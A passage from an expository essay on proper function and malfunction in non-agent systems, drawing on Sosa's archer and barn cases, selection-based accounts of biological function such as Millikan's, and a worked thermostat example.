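# Proper function in systems that are not agents: thermostats, puppets and working by accident

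## The basic concepts: success, competence and luck in an archer's shot

In philosophy, a thing's proper function is what it is supposed to do. A heart is supposed to pump blood and a thermostat to regulate a room's temperature, even when damage prevents them from doing so. Philosophers of biology use the idea to distinguish healthy organs from diseased ones. Philosophers of technology apply it to tools and machines, and some epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) apply it to eyesight and memory. Hearts and thermostats have no intentions, so the standard for judging them must come from something else. It cannot come directly from their results, because a room can be cold despite a sound thermostat if the furnace has died, and warm despite a faulty one if the sun heats it.

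*Behaviour* is whatever a system does or undergoes, described without any standard of good or bad. For example, a heart contracts seventy times in a minute. *Performance* is behaviour judged against an aim, whether or not the system intends that aim. The same contractions become a performance once a doctor asks how well they move blood. *Success* means that the intended or assigned result comes about, for whatever reason. If a machine keeps a patient's blood circulating during surgery, that result comes about even though the heart does nothing to produce it.

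A system keeps its *proper function* even when it fails to perform it, so a stopped heart is still supposed to pump. The standard set by a proper function presupposes *normal conditions*, which need not be usual. The normal conditions for an airbag include a crash, though most airbags are never in one. A *malfunction* is a failure caused by a defect in the system rather than by its surroundings. A heart with a torn valve malfunctions, but a healthy heart that has too little blood to pump because the patient is bleeding from a wound fails without malfunctioning.

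### Accurate, adroit, apt

The best-known way to distinguish working well from getting good results comes from the epistemologist Ernest Sosa. He wants to explain why knowing something is better than being right about it by luck, and he treats a belief as a shot at the truth, like an archer's shot at a target. In *Knowing full well*, Sosa (2008) assesses an archer's shot in three ways. The shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows the archer's skill, and *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit.

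A shot can easily meet one of the first two assessments without meeting the other. A hopeless tennis player may happen to serve an ace, which is accurate but not adroit, while a fine archer's adroit shot may miss because of a gust. Sosa uses his central example to show that a shot with both qualities may still lack something.

An archer releases an arrow well. A gust blows it off course, so that it would miss the target, but a second gust happens to blow it back and it lands in the bull's-eye. The shot is accurate, because it hit. It is also adroit because, as Sosa explains in a footnote, the arrow's angle, direction and speed at release would have taken it to the bull's-eye "in relevantly normal conditions". But the shot is not apt, since it hit because the second gust made up for the first.

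The footnote is important because it makes a shot's adroitness depend on what the release *would* lead to in the right conditions, so the adroitness is settled before the arrow lands. Without the second gust, the arrow would miss, but the shot would be just as adroit. We can judge a system in the same way, by what it would do in its normal conditions, whatever results it actually produces.

The word "because" raises a difficulty. The archer's skill contributed to the hit even in the two-gust case, since after a wild release the same gusts would have carried the arrow somewhere else. So aptness must require more than that the skill was one of the causes. Sosa says the success must *manifest* the competence, but he does not define manifesting in the article, and a reader has to infer its meaning from the cases. These are clear enough at the extremes (calm air, two freak gusts) but would get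 harder in between, for example in a light breeze that the archer had partly allowed for.

An *apt performance* is one that succeeds because of the performer's competence. An *accidental success* is a right result that the system's own working does not explain. The two-gust shot was skilled, but its success was accidental. Sosa adds that a performance with an aim also acquires what he calls an induced aim, which is to bring the result about and not merely to have it occur. The two-gust shot achieves its original aim but not the induced one. Even if someone rejects induced aims, he says, apt performances are still better, as performances, than those that succeed only by luck.

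"Better" here means only better as a performance with a certain aim. For Sosa, a shot fired in self-defence that misses the attacker's head but hits the shoulder and stops the attack is a poor shot with a valuable outcome, and a murderer's shot may be an excellent one. *Can Performance Epistemology Explain Higher Epistemic Value?*, a paper critical of Sosa's wider project, also holds that whether something is good in this sense is independent of whether it is good all things considered. The same is true of devices, so a landmine can work properly without being good overall.

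### Seat, shape and situation

A *competence* is a system's disposition to succeed when it is in good order and suitably placed. A disposition is a fact about what something would do, so it can be present while nothing happens, as a glass is fragile even when it sits on a shelf. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, a survey of Sosa's writings, traces the condition about good order and suitable placement to a 1981 paper, in which he required only that a way of forming beliefs lead to truth given the subject's "normal state and surroundings". He later divided the condition into parts.

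The three parts of what Sosa calls a complete competence are the seat, the shape and the situation. The seat is the innermost skill, the abilities built into the performer. The shape is the performer's present state, and the situation is where the performer is and what the surroundings are like. Greco's review of Sosa's 2021 book *Epistemic Explanations* illustrates the parts with a driver, using Sosa's newer label "skill" for the seat. A good driver has certain trained dispositions (skill), but she may or may not be awake and sober (shape), or on a sound road in good weather (situation). For the archer, Sosa's *Telic Virtue Epistemology* lists distance and light under situation, and things such as being tired or alert under shape.

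A first-rate archer shooting in a storm can miss repeatedly even if she is rested and sober and releases well. Her innermost skill and her shape are intact, but her situation is wrong, so she lacks the complete competence to hit the target at that moment. Her misses do not count against her skill, because shooting in a storm does not test it. To judge it from her hits and misses, an observer would need to see her shoot in the conditions Sosa lists in the 2008 article: no wind, enough light and a distance within proper bounds.

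Sosa (2010) makes the same argument about eyesight in *Replies to My Critics*. A person looking at coloured surfaces in bad light lacks the complete competence and makes many mistakes, but still has good colour vision, because having it depends on how they would do in good light. A drunk archer, who is in bad shape, also keeps her innermost skill, but she misses because something is wrong with her, so her miss is closer to a malfunction than the sober archer's miss in the storm.

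If failures in unsuitable conditions never count, an incompetent archer can excuse every miss by calling the conditions unsuitable. There are also always some conditions in which he would hit, such as a target one foot away. So something other than the performer's record has to determine which conditions are relevant. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, Sosa answered in 2010 that the conditions in which a society values good performance help to settle this. For example, people care how well someone sees when sober, alert and in decent light, so those conditions define good eyesight.

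That is a reasonable answer for archery, which people invented. It is less obviously right for a heart, which had a function before anybody valued its performance. For organs, many philosophers take the standard from natural selection. Sosa's three-part analysis does not depend on which answer is correct. It needs some source for the relevant conditions, which can be a sport's rules, a designer's plan or an evolutionary history.

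### Aims without intentions

The archer intends to hit the target, so she is a slightly misleading model for systems that do not intend anything. Sosa explicitly means his account to cover those systems too. In the 2008 article, he writes that all sorts of things can perform well or ill, and he names rational agents, biological organs, designed instruments and structures with a function, such as a bridge. When a heart beats, it may perform well in helping the blood circulate. When a thermostat activates a furnace, he says, "it may perform well in keeping the ambient temperature comfortable".

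A puppet under a puppeteer's control performs well, Sosa says, if its hinges are smooth and well oiled, so that its limbs respond smoothly. People credit the puppet, as they credit a bridge that withstands a storm, if the good performance "flows appropriately from its state and constitution". The puppet therefore produces performances, but it would be "quite a stretch" to call it an agent. Sosa (2010) rewords this in the book *Knowing Full Well* to say that it would be a stretch to consider the puppet any more of an agent than the bridge is. The book also in effect applies the idea of aptness to the bridge, by adding that it may have stood because it was strong and well made, "and not just because the storm subsided at the last minute".

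In Sosa's view, human beings differ from all of these because they have reasons *for which* they act and which motivate them. He writes that the thermostat and the heart "do have their aims" (he does not include the puppet in that sentence), but no aim motivates a thermostat. He qualifies this in a footnote. If someone holds a torch near a thermostat in a room that is already cool, it will switch on the air conditioner, and in some broad sense it then has a reason for what it does. Sosa calls this a metaphorical extension, if only because human motivation is so much more complex.

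*Telic Virtue Epistemology* calls some aims intentional, like the archer's, and others functional or teleological, meaning that they belong to a thing because of what it is for. It gives human perception as an example of the second kind. A person's visual system aims to represent the surroundings accurately, and it does so without the person trying to see anything in particular. So even within one person, some performances, such as perception and the heartbeat, can go well or badly although nobody undertakes them.

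An *agent*, in a broad sense, is a system organised to pursue goals using its own representations of its surroundings. Many animals that never weigh reasons would meet this definition. Sosa's notion of a rational agent is more demanding, because it requires acting for reasons. On either definition, a system can have a proper function, and perform well or badly, without being an agent.

### Working properly and succeeding: four combinations

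A system may or may not work properly, and the result may or may not come about, which gives four combinations. Sosa's examples, slightly extended, cover all four.

| | The result comes about | The result does not come about |
|---|---|---|
| **The system works properly** | A skilled shot hits in still air; a strong bridge outlasts a storm | A skilled shot goes wide in a gust |
| **The system does not work properly** | A hopeless player's wild serve lands as an ace; a weak bridge stands only because the storm dies down | A puppet's arm sticks on a rusty hinge and the gesture fails |

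The bottom right is plain malfunction, and the top right is failure caused by the surroundings. The bottom left is the most likely to mislead, since an observer who looks only at results will think the weak bridge is strong until the next storm. A single outcome shows which column a case belongs in, but finding the row requires knowing how the system would have done in its normal conditions, which takes repeated trials or an inspection of how the system is built.

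The two-gust shot goes in the top left, next to the ordinary good shot in still air, even though the ordinary shot is apt and the two-gust shot succeeds by accident. So the table cannot replace Sosa's third assessment. Answering yes to both earlier questions does not settle whether the proper working *explains* the result.

The table also doesn't show how the system came to be in working order or how long it will stay that way. Suppose a loose wire in a device happens to rest against the right terminal, so that the device works today but will stop when somebody slams a door. This device has an *accidental constitution*, an internal arrangement that does the job at present but is in place, or stays in place, only by chance. A *stable constitution* is an internal arrangement that keeps the system able to do its job over time and through ordinary disturbances. An accidental constitution differs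 from an accidental success. The device with the loose wire may produce today's result by doing what it is supposed to do, so that the result itself is not a fluke.

A shot can be apt in Sosa's sense despite this kind of fragility. He writes that it does not matter how easily the competence could have been lost at the time of the performance. His example is a hunter who shoots on a stormy day after drinking almost enough to destroy his competence. The wind happens to drop as he shoots, and he hits his target. Sosa says the shot is "quite apt", through a stroke of luck. The hit came from skill in suitable conditions, however briefly both were present. It was still a bad shot to take because the risk was far too high, which Sosa assesses separately as a matter of meta-aptness.

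### The real barn among fakes

If luck may supply the conditions, aptness may not keep out luck at all. The standard case is about belief. Kvanvig (2010), in *Sosa's Virtue Epistemology*, credits its invention to Carl Ginet and its fame to a 1976 paper by Alvin Goldman. The people of a rural district have put up fake barns, which are only fronts, and have inadvertently left one real barn standing. A driver who knows nothing of this notices just one barn-like object, which happens to be the real barn, and believes that it is a barn. Her eyesight is good and she uses it in conditions that suit it, so her belief looks apt. Yet Kvanvig holds, as many epistemologists have, that she does not *know* it is a barn, since she would have been wrong about almost any other barn-like object in the district. If her belief is apt but is not knowledge, then Sosa's claim that knowledge is apt belief is false.

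In *Replies to My Critics* Sosa accepts that the belief is apt and concludes that the driver does know, at the level he calls animal knowledge. This requires only a belief that is true because of the believer's first-order competence. She lacks reflective knowledge, which also requires second-order competence in judging that she knows. She trusts her eyes by default, as everyone does when nothing seems wrong, but in this district that trust would too easily mislead her, because a fake front gives no sign of being one.

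Sosa has since moved further in the same direction, and *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* reports that in the 2021 book he grants the driver reflective knowledge too. Greco explains the reasoning through a baseball player who makes a superb catch under floodlights that, unknown to him, could easily have failed. The player may take working lights for granted, and the possibility of darkness doesn't affect how well he played. To address the remaining unease, Sosa adds a further grade, secure knowledge, for cases in which the competence is securely in place. Greco doubts that Sosa's theory of what people may assume by default is needed, but he thinks the idea of security can stand without it.

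The reply does identify a real difference between the driver and the archer with the two gusts. Luck comes between the archer's skill and the hit, whereas nothing comes between the driver's skill and her success. The light is good, the barn is real, and her eyes respond to it as they should. Luck only put her in front of this barn and not another. So it is not arbitrary to call her belief apt and the archer's shot inapt.

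But the reply depends on defining her situation narrowly. For Sosa, the relevant condition is that the front she is looking at has a barn behind it. If her situation included the whole district, it would be a bad one for identifying barns by sight, as a storm is for archery. She would then lack the complete competence, and her belief would not be apt. The definition of aptness doesn't specify how wide a situation is. The comparison with the floodlights supports the narrow reading, but a critic can answer that catches and knowledge need not follow the same rule. According to *Can Performance Epistemology Explain Higher Epistemic Value?*, some epistemologists respond to such counterexamples with hybrid accounts, which keep aptness as a central ingredient of knowledge and add something to it.

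Part of the dispute does not apply to systems that are not agents. Sosa's earlier remedy grants the driver one level of knowledge but not another, and this has no counterpart in a heart or a bridge, since neither has beliefs about what it is doing. The question of security still applies. A bridge can stand through a storm because it is strong, even if one more cold night would have sheared the bolts that make it strong.

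## The heart and the sperm cell: standards that come from selection

An archer can miss because she is aiming at something, and a bridge can fall short of its engineer's plan. Most philosophers in this debate assume that nobody planned the human heart, yet doctors call some hearts defective. One old response attributes such judgements to the way people think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, Immanuel Kant held that people inevitably understand living things as if they were systems with goals. This leaves open whether a heart can really fail at anything. To show that it can, a philosopher needs a natural process that could give the heart its job without a designer.

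In a 1973 article, the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed, in essence, that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, judged that much of the literature since Wright's article had in effect refined his idea, although several of the writers resisted that description.

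A heart cannot be there because of its own pumping, since it has to form before it can pump. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, raises this objection to explaining any part's presence by its function. Someone can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height, and in his view circulation likewise does not explain why the heart is there.

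Cummins allows an exception for artefacts. A sundial's pointer is there because it casts a shadow that tells the time, but only in the sense that somebody expected it to and put it there for that reason. Suppose the "sundial" is really a lump of stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed. Local people may have told the time by it for centuries, and that may even have become its function, but it does not explain why the stone is there. The exception does not cover hearts either, because nobody put them in place deliberately.

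An obvious repair is to explain a heart's presence by what earlier hearts did, but Wright rejected this. Millikan notes in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that Wright did not want his formula to reduce to a statement about what things like X did in the past. She objects that he never explains how a truth about the present can cause something else in the present. A simpler difficulty is that a stopped heart does not pump, so it cannot literally be there because it pumps.

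### Copies, ancestors and effects

Ruth Millikan makes the repair that Wright refused, and she denies that her account overlaps with his at all. Her full definition of a proper function takes up two chapters of a 1984 book. The rough version in the 1989 article applies to a heart in three steps:

1. The heart is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier hearts.
2. Earlier hearts actually pumped blood, partly because of the properties that later hearts copied from them, such as their chambers and valves.
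3. The present heart exists partly because those earlier hearts pumped. Animals with working hearts lived long enough to reproduce, and so passed on the genes for making hearts.

In *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, Graham (2023) applies the same reasoning to beetles. A population of green and brown beetles lives on brown trees, and birds eat the ones they can see. Brown beetles survive more often and have brown offspring, until only brown beetles remain. Today's beetles are brown because that colour hid their ancestors from birds, so the colour's function is camouflage.

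In this kind of explanation, the cause comes before the effect. This avoids the absurdity in the simple reading of Wright's formula, that a heart would have to be the cause of its own presence. The explanation also does not require anyone to deduce that there must be hearts from the fact that blood circulates. Cummins is right that an artificial pump can do the same work, but such a pump does not owe its existence to ancestors that pumped blood in animals.

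The second branch of the definition covers things that are not copies of anything with the same job. If a device has a function and normally performs it by making something, its product has a *derived* proper function. Millikan's *A Bet With Peacocke* describes identical twins, one a violinist with callouses on the fingertips of her left hand and the other a clarinettist with a callous on her right thumb. The twins share their genes and the history of selection behind their callouses, but the violinist's callouses protect her fingertips and the clarinettist's protects her thumb. The clarinettist's callous can have this function even if no ancestor had one like it, because the process that forms callouses spread because it protected skin wherever something rubbed it.

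Some consequences of the definition are odd. Under its main branch, the first organ to pump blood did not have pumping as its proper function, however well it pumped, because nothing before it had done so. Graham makes the general point that there can be bad cases now only if there were good cases in the past. A perfect duplicate of a living person that came together by chance would also have a heart without a function, and Millikan accepts this result.

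William Harvey announced the heart's function in the seventeenth century, knowing nothing about natural selection. Millikan reports that Wright and several others used this as an objection to definitions of function that mention evolution. She replies that she is not trying to report what people have in mind when they use the word "function". People recognised water long before chemists found out that it is H₂O, and Harvey could likewise identify the heart's function correctly without knowing what makes it a function. The reply works if functions form a natural kind, as water does. Millikan doesn't claim to prove that in advance, and says the ultimate defence of her definition is its theoretical usefulness.

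Other philosophers have loosened the requirement of copying. Justin Garson, whose version Graham discusses, lets a trait have a function if its effects explain why it *persisted* while rivals in the same population disappeared. His main example is neurons, which do not copy themselves. Some survive because of what they do, and others die off. Garson argues that we should attribute functions to neurons as much as to beetles' colours, since in both cases an effect explains why one variant is still there and another is not. Graham accepts the argument and concludes that an item with no ancestors can acquire a function during its own lifetime.

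### Normal conditions and the sperm cell

A mouse is disposed to run from a cat, but not under water, at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit, or just after swallowing cyanide. Philosophers usually deal with such cases by adding "in normal conditions", and Millikan asks what the phrase can mean.

"Normal conditions" cannot mean the conditions in which the mouse works properly, because the phrase was supposed to help define proper working. It also cannot mean average conditions in the universe, which are those of nearly empty space close to absolute zero. Average conditions for mice fail too. Millikan imagines that someone throws every mouse except one, called Amos, into outer space. The average mouse is then in a vacuum, and the main thing Amos is disposed to do in those "normal" conditions is explode. Ideal conditions are no better, because a mouse's ideal world has no cats.

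For Millikan, normal conditions are those mice were in when their dispositions actually helped them survive. In her 1984 book she capitalises the word to distinguish it from the everyday word for what is usual. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction Defended*, explains that a *Normal* condition is one that a description of the part's proper performance has to mention. Nobody can describe how hearts kept animals alive without mentioning a supply of blood, so a supply of blood is a Normal condition for a heart. The colour of the animal's fur isn't one, however common that colour was, because the description doesn't need to mention it.

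Sperm cells show that what is Normal can be rare, because almost none of them ever fertilise an egg. Sullivan-Bissett marks the difference with a capital letter, saying that sperm *Normally* fertilise eggs but do not *normally* do so. Graham puts the necessary rate of success at "Once in a billion". Such a low rate is enough because only the sperm cells that fertilise an egg pass anything on. Every man who produces sperm grew from an egg that one of them fertilised, as did his father and grandfather.

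A healthy sperm cell that swims vigorously and dies without coming near an egg has worked properly. It failed only because it lacked a Normal condition, an egg within reach. A skilled archer who misses in a storm also fails because of the conditions, but for sperm the conditions are almost always unfavorable. A sperm cell whose tail cannot beat has something wrong with it, and it would have failed even beside an egg. Both cells have the same result as hundreds of millions of others, so nobody could find the standard for sperm by counting results.

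A part's history of selection determines both what it is supposed to do and how regularly it is supposed to do it. An animal whose heart pumped only once in a billion beats would have left no descendants. Graham concludes that the function of a heart is to pump blood *reliably*, because reliable hearts were selected over less reliable ones. Selection did not require the same reliability of individual sperm cells. Mating displays are in between, and Millikan thinks it quite possible that the typical display fails to attract a mate.

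The history also determines *how* the part is supposed to produce its effect. A honey bee that has found nectar dances in the hive. The form of the dance corresponds to the nectar's location, and other bees fly there. If the dance is wrong but a strong wind blows the bees onto nectar somewhere else, Millikan says in *A Bet With Peacocke* that the dance has its proper effect for merely accidental reasons. Usually, when bees found nectar, they did so because it was where the dance indicated, and this is why the dance spread. She calls this the normal explanation. A few ancestral bees may also have reached nectar on a lucky wind, but this makes no difference because the explanation has to cover the bulk of past successes.

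The archer's two-gust shot left open what makes a success manifest a competence. For a trait with a history of selection, we have a more definite test, which is whether today's success came about the way past successes did. The test isn't perfectly precise, since a light breeze must have helped or hindered many ancestral bees too, but it doesn't depend on an observer's sense of which successes deserve credit.

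Something can also work properly when it has no chance of success. Graham imagines a heart that surgeons have removed from the chest, still beating as it should while orange juice runs through it. This heart works properly without doing what hearts are supposed to do.

### The diseased heart and three other accounts

The opposite case is a heart so diseased that it could not pump blood under any conditions. By Millikan's definition, it still has the function of pumping, because the three steps require only that it have the right ancestors, not that it be able to pump. She regards cases like this as the real test of a theory of function. Words such as "heart", "kidney" and "can opener" group things by what they are for, and anything in such a group can be broken or malformed. A theory has to explain why the members that don't work still belong to the group.

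Resemblance does not explain why a defective thing still belongs to its category. A piece of driftwood may look very like an oar without being one, and a can opener built on a completely new principle may look like no earlier can opener and still be one, even if it doesn't work. Defective things are not merely borderline members of their category, either. Millikan says that a monograph may be a borderline case of a book, but nobody would call it a defective book. Calling a heart defective means holding it to a standard, and the theory must explain where that standard comes from.

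Cummins defines a part's function by what the part can do now. He explains how a whole system does something complicated by listing the simpler things its parts can do. The heart's function in the circulatory system is to pump, because its capacity to pump helps explain how the system moves blood around the body. This account describes much work in physiology well, and physiologists can do that work without knowing anything about evolution. But on this account a part must be *able* to do a thing in order to have it as a function, so a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping and isn't failing at anything.

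Cummins's account also arguably gives clouds the function of making rain, because the rain they make helps to explain how the water cycle keeps soil moist. Yet a cloud that drifts away without raining has not failed at anything. From such cases, Millikan concludes that Cummins has defined what it is to *function as* something, which is different from having a function in the sense of a purpose. Cummins deliberately set purposes aside, so the two accounts are not quite rivals. One can use his analysis to explain how blood circulates and Millikan's to explain why a heart that cannot pump is defective. *Biological mistake theory and the question of function*, a paper about the errors that organisms make, also leaves room for the selection account within a more pluralistic view of function.

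Christopher Boorse, a philosopher of medicine, uses statistics to supply the standard that Cummins's account lacks. *Functions*, by Bigelow and Pargetter, mentions his view among the "goal theories". In Boorse's papers of the 1970s, a part's function is what it contributes to the organism's survival and reproduction, and a part works normally if it contributes about as efficiently as is typical for the organism's species, age and sex. The diseased heart has a function because hearts in the species typically pump, and it is defective because it falls well below the typical level. This fits medical practice, where a doctor compares a patient's heart with other people's hearts rather than with those of ancestors.

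The account has trouble with diseases that everyone has. Suppose a defect spreads until every human heart pumps at half its former strength. The typical heart is now weak, so no heart falls below the typical level and none counts as diseased. Boorse saw the problem, since tooth decay is nearly universal, and added a clause under which damage from the environment counts as disease however common it is. This covers tooth decay but not a universal inherited defect. He could instead average over many generations, but then the standard would depend on history too, although not on selection.

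On the selection account, the weakened hearts all fall short of the standard, because they descend from hearts that spread because they pumped at full strength. But Sullivan-Bissett reports that versions of the account often refer to *recent* selection, so that vestigial organs do not keep functions their ancestors had long ago. If people lived with half-strength hearts for long enough, and selection began to favour the best of those, the standard would presumably fall too. No one has said exactly how recent the selection must be.

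The organisational account bases function on the fact that a living body keeps itself going, without referring to ancestors or averages. The heart pumps blood to all the tissues, including its own muscle, and the tissues keep the heart alive. On this view, a part has a function if it helps maintain the present system that maintains it. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, treats self-maintenance of this general kind as the main alternative to selection for philosophers who think that natural functions are real. On the organisational account, the first heart in history had a function from the start, which many people will find more natural than Millikan's verdict.

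This account can handle a weak heart, which contributes something but less than the rest of the body needs, and so falls short of a standard set by those needs. A stopped heart is harder to handle because it contributes nothing. If a machine takes over its work, the body maintains itself without the heart, and it is hard to see what function the heart still has. A defender can answer that the other organs still depend on a pump in that position, so the stopped heart is failing to do what hearts in such bodies do. This answer is sensible, but it moves the function from the individual heart to hearts in general. The defender then has to explain why the stopped organ counts as a heart, and the most obvious explanation is where it came from.

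### Does a defective heart belong with the others?

Paul Sheldon Davies, a philosopher of biology, argues that the selection account has no advantage with the diseased heart, though it seems to have a clear one. Sullivan-Bissett sets out his objection in order to answer it. The version Davies attacks is a chain of claims about a trait T: past Ts had a certain effect, organisms could inherit T, the effect helped those with T to reproduce more than those without it, and so Ts persisted or spread. Davies insists that "T" must mean the same thing throughout.

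Davies illustrates the choice of meanings for T with the peppered moth. Around Manchester, pale moths were hard for birds to see on lichen-covered trees until industrial soot killed the lichen and blackened the bark. By the end of the nineteenth century, dark moths had almost replaced them. If T is wing colour in general, it includes pale wings, and the account would assign them a function that only dark wings were selected for. So T must be the successful variety, dark wings. The same reasoning applies to hearts, since selection favoured hearts that could pump. If T is "heart that can pump", then a heart that cannot pump is not a T, so it doesn't have T's function and can't malfunction. Davies thinks the selection account explains malfunction no better than its rivals do.

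The natural reply is that membership goes by descent. Selection favoured hearts that could pump, but the survivors passed on a way of building hearts that sometimes produces a defective one. A defective heart exists because earlier hearts pumped, just as sound hearts do. Maarten Franssen, whom Sullivan-Bissett cites, disputes the step about the meaning of "T", arguing that selection for pumping requires only that ancestral hearts pumped on average, not that every one did. In that case T could include defective hearts from the beginning, and its meaning would never have to change. This seems the most economical answer to Davies, because it uses only what any account of selection must admit.

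Sullivan-Bissett concedes more to Davies but argues that his objection covers fewer cases. Even if a heart must be able to pump to join the group, it does not follow that it must remain able to pump to stay in it. A heart that beat well for fifty years before becoming diseased met the condition for joining long ago. Davies thinks that it drops out when it loses the capacity, but she finds no argument for this in his work. His objection would then apply only to hearts that were defective from the start. Since congenital defects are an important kind of malfunction, she thinks a good account has to cover them too.

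For these she holds that descent is necessary but not sufficient. A person's lungs also have a causal connection with ancestral hearts, since the ancestors would have died without those hearts, but lungs are not defective hearts. Development can also go so wrong that it leaves a shapeless lump of tissue in the chest, which is not a heart of any kind. She therefore adds that a defective heart must have one of a range of physical structures that come from roughly the same genetic process as the hearts of its successful ancestors. The range includes structures that cannot do the heart's job, so the account allows for malfunction.

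Her example is Holt-Oram syndrome, an inherited condition that affects about one person in 100,000. Mutations in a single gene, TBX5, disturb the development of the arms and the heart, and often leave a defect in the wall between the heart's left and right sides. Only one gene has gone wrong and the organ still works, though less well, so Sullivan-Bissett counts it as a malfunctioning heart. The example is a little too easy, because a heart that pumps poorly still pumps, and Davies's objection is strongest for one that never could. Whether that one counts as a malfunctioning heart depends on how wide the range is. She says this depends on which physical features selection has favoured, and that it can't be settled by reflection alone. The line between a malformed eye and a misplaced lump of tissue will be somewhat vague, as Millikan also accepts.

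Millikan has since come to doubt that true malfunction happens often, if at all. Sullivan-Bissett reports that Millikan now prefers to say that a part fails because some condition was not Normal, including the conditions in which the part developed. Suppose radiation damages an embryo so that its heart cannot pump without help. Sullivan-Bissett would say that the heart malfunctions, and Millikan that it formed in conditions that were not Normal. They agree that the heart is supposed to pump and cannot. Wherever the defect came from, it is now in the heart, so the heart malfunctions. A disadvantage of Millikan's wording is that it groups this heart with the healthy sperm cell that never met an egg, although only the heart needs repair.

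Descent can settle which things are hearts and what earlier hearts did, but Davies also doubts that this gives any heart something it *ought* to do. He would rather do without norms in nature altogether, a position Sullivan-Bissett does not challenge. Bauer, who believes that there are natural norms, thinks Davies's doubt deserves a proper answer. The Moon's gravity helps to explain the tides and its magnetic field does not, yet nobody infers that the Moon is *supposed* to raise tides. Some lineages survive and others die out, but it is not obvious why survival should count as meeting a standard. A defender of selection can point out that the Moon is not there because earlier moons raised tides, whereas a heart is there because earlier hearts pumped. This difference gives biologists a principled way to sort defective hearts from sound ones. Davies can accept the sorting and still deny that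 a defective heart fails to do something it ought to do.

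## The thermostat: working properly while the room stays cold

The standard for working properly is hard to find for a heart, but it should be easier to find for a thermostat, which has a designer and an owner who both want something from it. A thermostat is also simple enough that anyone can calculate what it would do in any weather.

A basic room thermostat has a sensor, a dial and a switch. The sensor takes on the temperature of the air around it (in older models it is a strip of two metals that bends as it warms). Someone uses the dial to choose the *set point*, the temperature they want. The switch is a pair of electrical contacts, which turn the heater on when they touch and off when they separate. If they touched and separated at the same temperature, the heater would keep flicking on and off, so manufacturers leave a gap between the two temperatures, called the *switching band*. For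 example, if the set point is 20 °C, the contacts close when the sensor cools to 19.5 °C, open when it warms to 20.5 °C, and stay as they are in between.

Suppose also that the heater produces either 6 kW or nothing, and that the house loses 200 W for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. The temperature is steady when the heat coming in equals the heat going out, so a heater that runs constantly keeps the house 6,000 ÷ 200 = 30 degrees warmer than the outside. A heater that runs half the time keeps it 15 degrees warmer on average.

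### One house in four situations

When it is 0 °C outside, the house needs 4,000 W to stay at 20 °C, two thirds of the heater's maximum output. If it takes 2 kWh to warm the house and its contents by one degree, the heater runs for about an hour while the room warms from 19.5 °C to 20.5 °C, then stays off for about half an hour while the room cools back down. The thermostat works properly, and the room stays close to the temperature somebody wanted.

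On a night at −15 °C the house would need 7,000 W, but the heater supplies only 6,000. Once the room has cooled to 19.5 °C the contacts close, and they stay closed because the room never warms to 20.5 °C. The temperature falls slowly towards 15 °C and stays there. The thermostat is still doing what it should, keeping the heater on while the room is cold. The room stays cold because the heater is too small for the weather.

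Now suppose that a surge of current has welded the contacts together and it is −10 °C outside. The heater runs all the time, and its 6,000 W exactly matches the heat the house loses at 20 °C, so the room stays at 20 °C. Its temperature is even steadier than it would be with a working thermostat, which switches the heater on and off. But the thermostat is broken, and the room is at the right temperature only by accident. If it were 0 °C outside, the same fault would heat the room to 30 °C.

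At −10 °C, a sound thermostat would behave the same as one with welded contacts. Its contacts would close at 19.5 °C and the room would warm towards 20 °C without reaching the 20.5 °C at which they open. If two neighbouring houses had one device each, both would have the same room temperature, closed contacts and a heater running constantly. They would match at −15 °C too, with both rooms at 15 °C. On those nights, the devices differ only in what they would do if something changed. An owner can tell which one they have by turning the dial down to 10 °C, which stops the heater only if the thermostat is sound.

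Finally, somebody puts a lamp under a working thermostat, which keeps the sensor 4 °C warmer than the room. The contacts close when the room is at 15.5 °C and open when it is at 16.5 °C. When it is 0 °C outside, the heater runs a little over half the time and the room stays near 16 °C. The switch always responds correctly to the sensor, and the owner only has to move the lamp.

| Situation | What the contacts do | Room temperature | Is the thermostat in order? | Is the room at 20 °C? |
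|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C outside | Close and open in turn | About 20 °C | Yes | Yes |
| −15 °C outside | Stay closed | 15 °C | Yes | No |
| −10 °C outside, contacts welded | Stay closed | 20 °C | No | Yes |
| 0 °C outside, lamp under the sensor | Close and open in turn | About 16 °C | Yes | No |

These verdicts depend on two assumptions that somebody or something has to settle. The first is that the normal conditions for a room thermostat include a heater strong enough for the weather and a sensor at the same temperature as the room. The second is that the 20 °C on the dial is meant for the room and not just for the sensor.

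### Reading the goal off the behaviour

The boldest answer is that the thermostat's own behaviour settles them. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, which helped to start cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to make purpose respectable by describing only what goes into an object and what comes out, ignoring its inner structure. They called an object's behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. They kept the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by *negative feedback*, in which the remaining distance from the goal steers what the object does next.

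Rosenblueth and colleagues' example of a machine with a purpose of its own is a torpedo that seeks its target. A clock does not qualify, because its hands move in an orderly way but not towards any final condition. A gun doesn't either, since someone can fire it at random. Their article never mentions a thermostat, but Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a history of such ideas, classes thermostats with torpedoes and finds the example in psychological and philosophical papers from 1916 and 1917. Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted a purposeful object to supply its own energy. A thermostat only switches heat that comes from elsewhere, so the object here has to be the thermostat and heater together.

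The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, whom Nahas discusses, described the pattern well as one in which the surroundings vary, the response varies with them, and the outcome stays constant. In the example, the heater runs half the time when it is 5 °C outside, two thirds of the time at 0 °C and five sixths of the time at −5 °C, and the room averages 20 °C throughout. With welded contacts, the heater runs all the time and the room goes from 35 °C to 25 °C over the same range. So someone who watches for long enough, in different weather, can tell the sound thermostat from the broken one without opening the case. They can also work out that the sound thermostat corrects towards 20 °C, even if they arrive in a cold spell when the room is at 15 °C.

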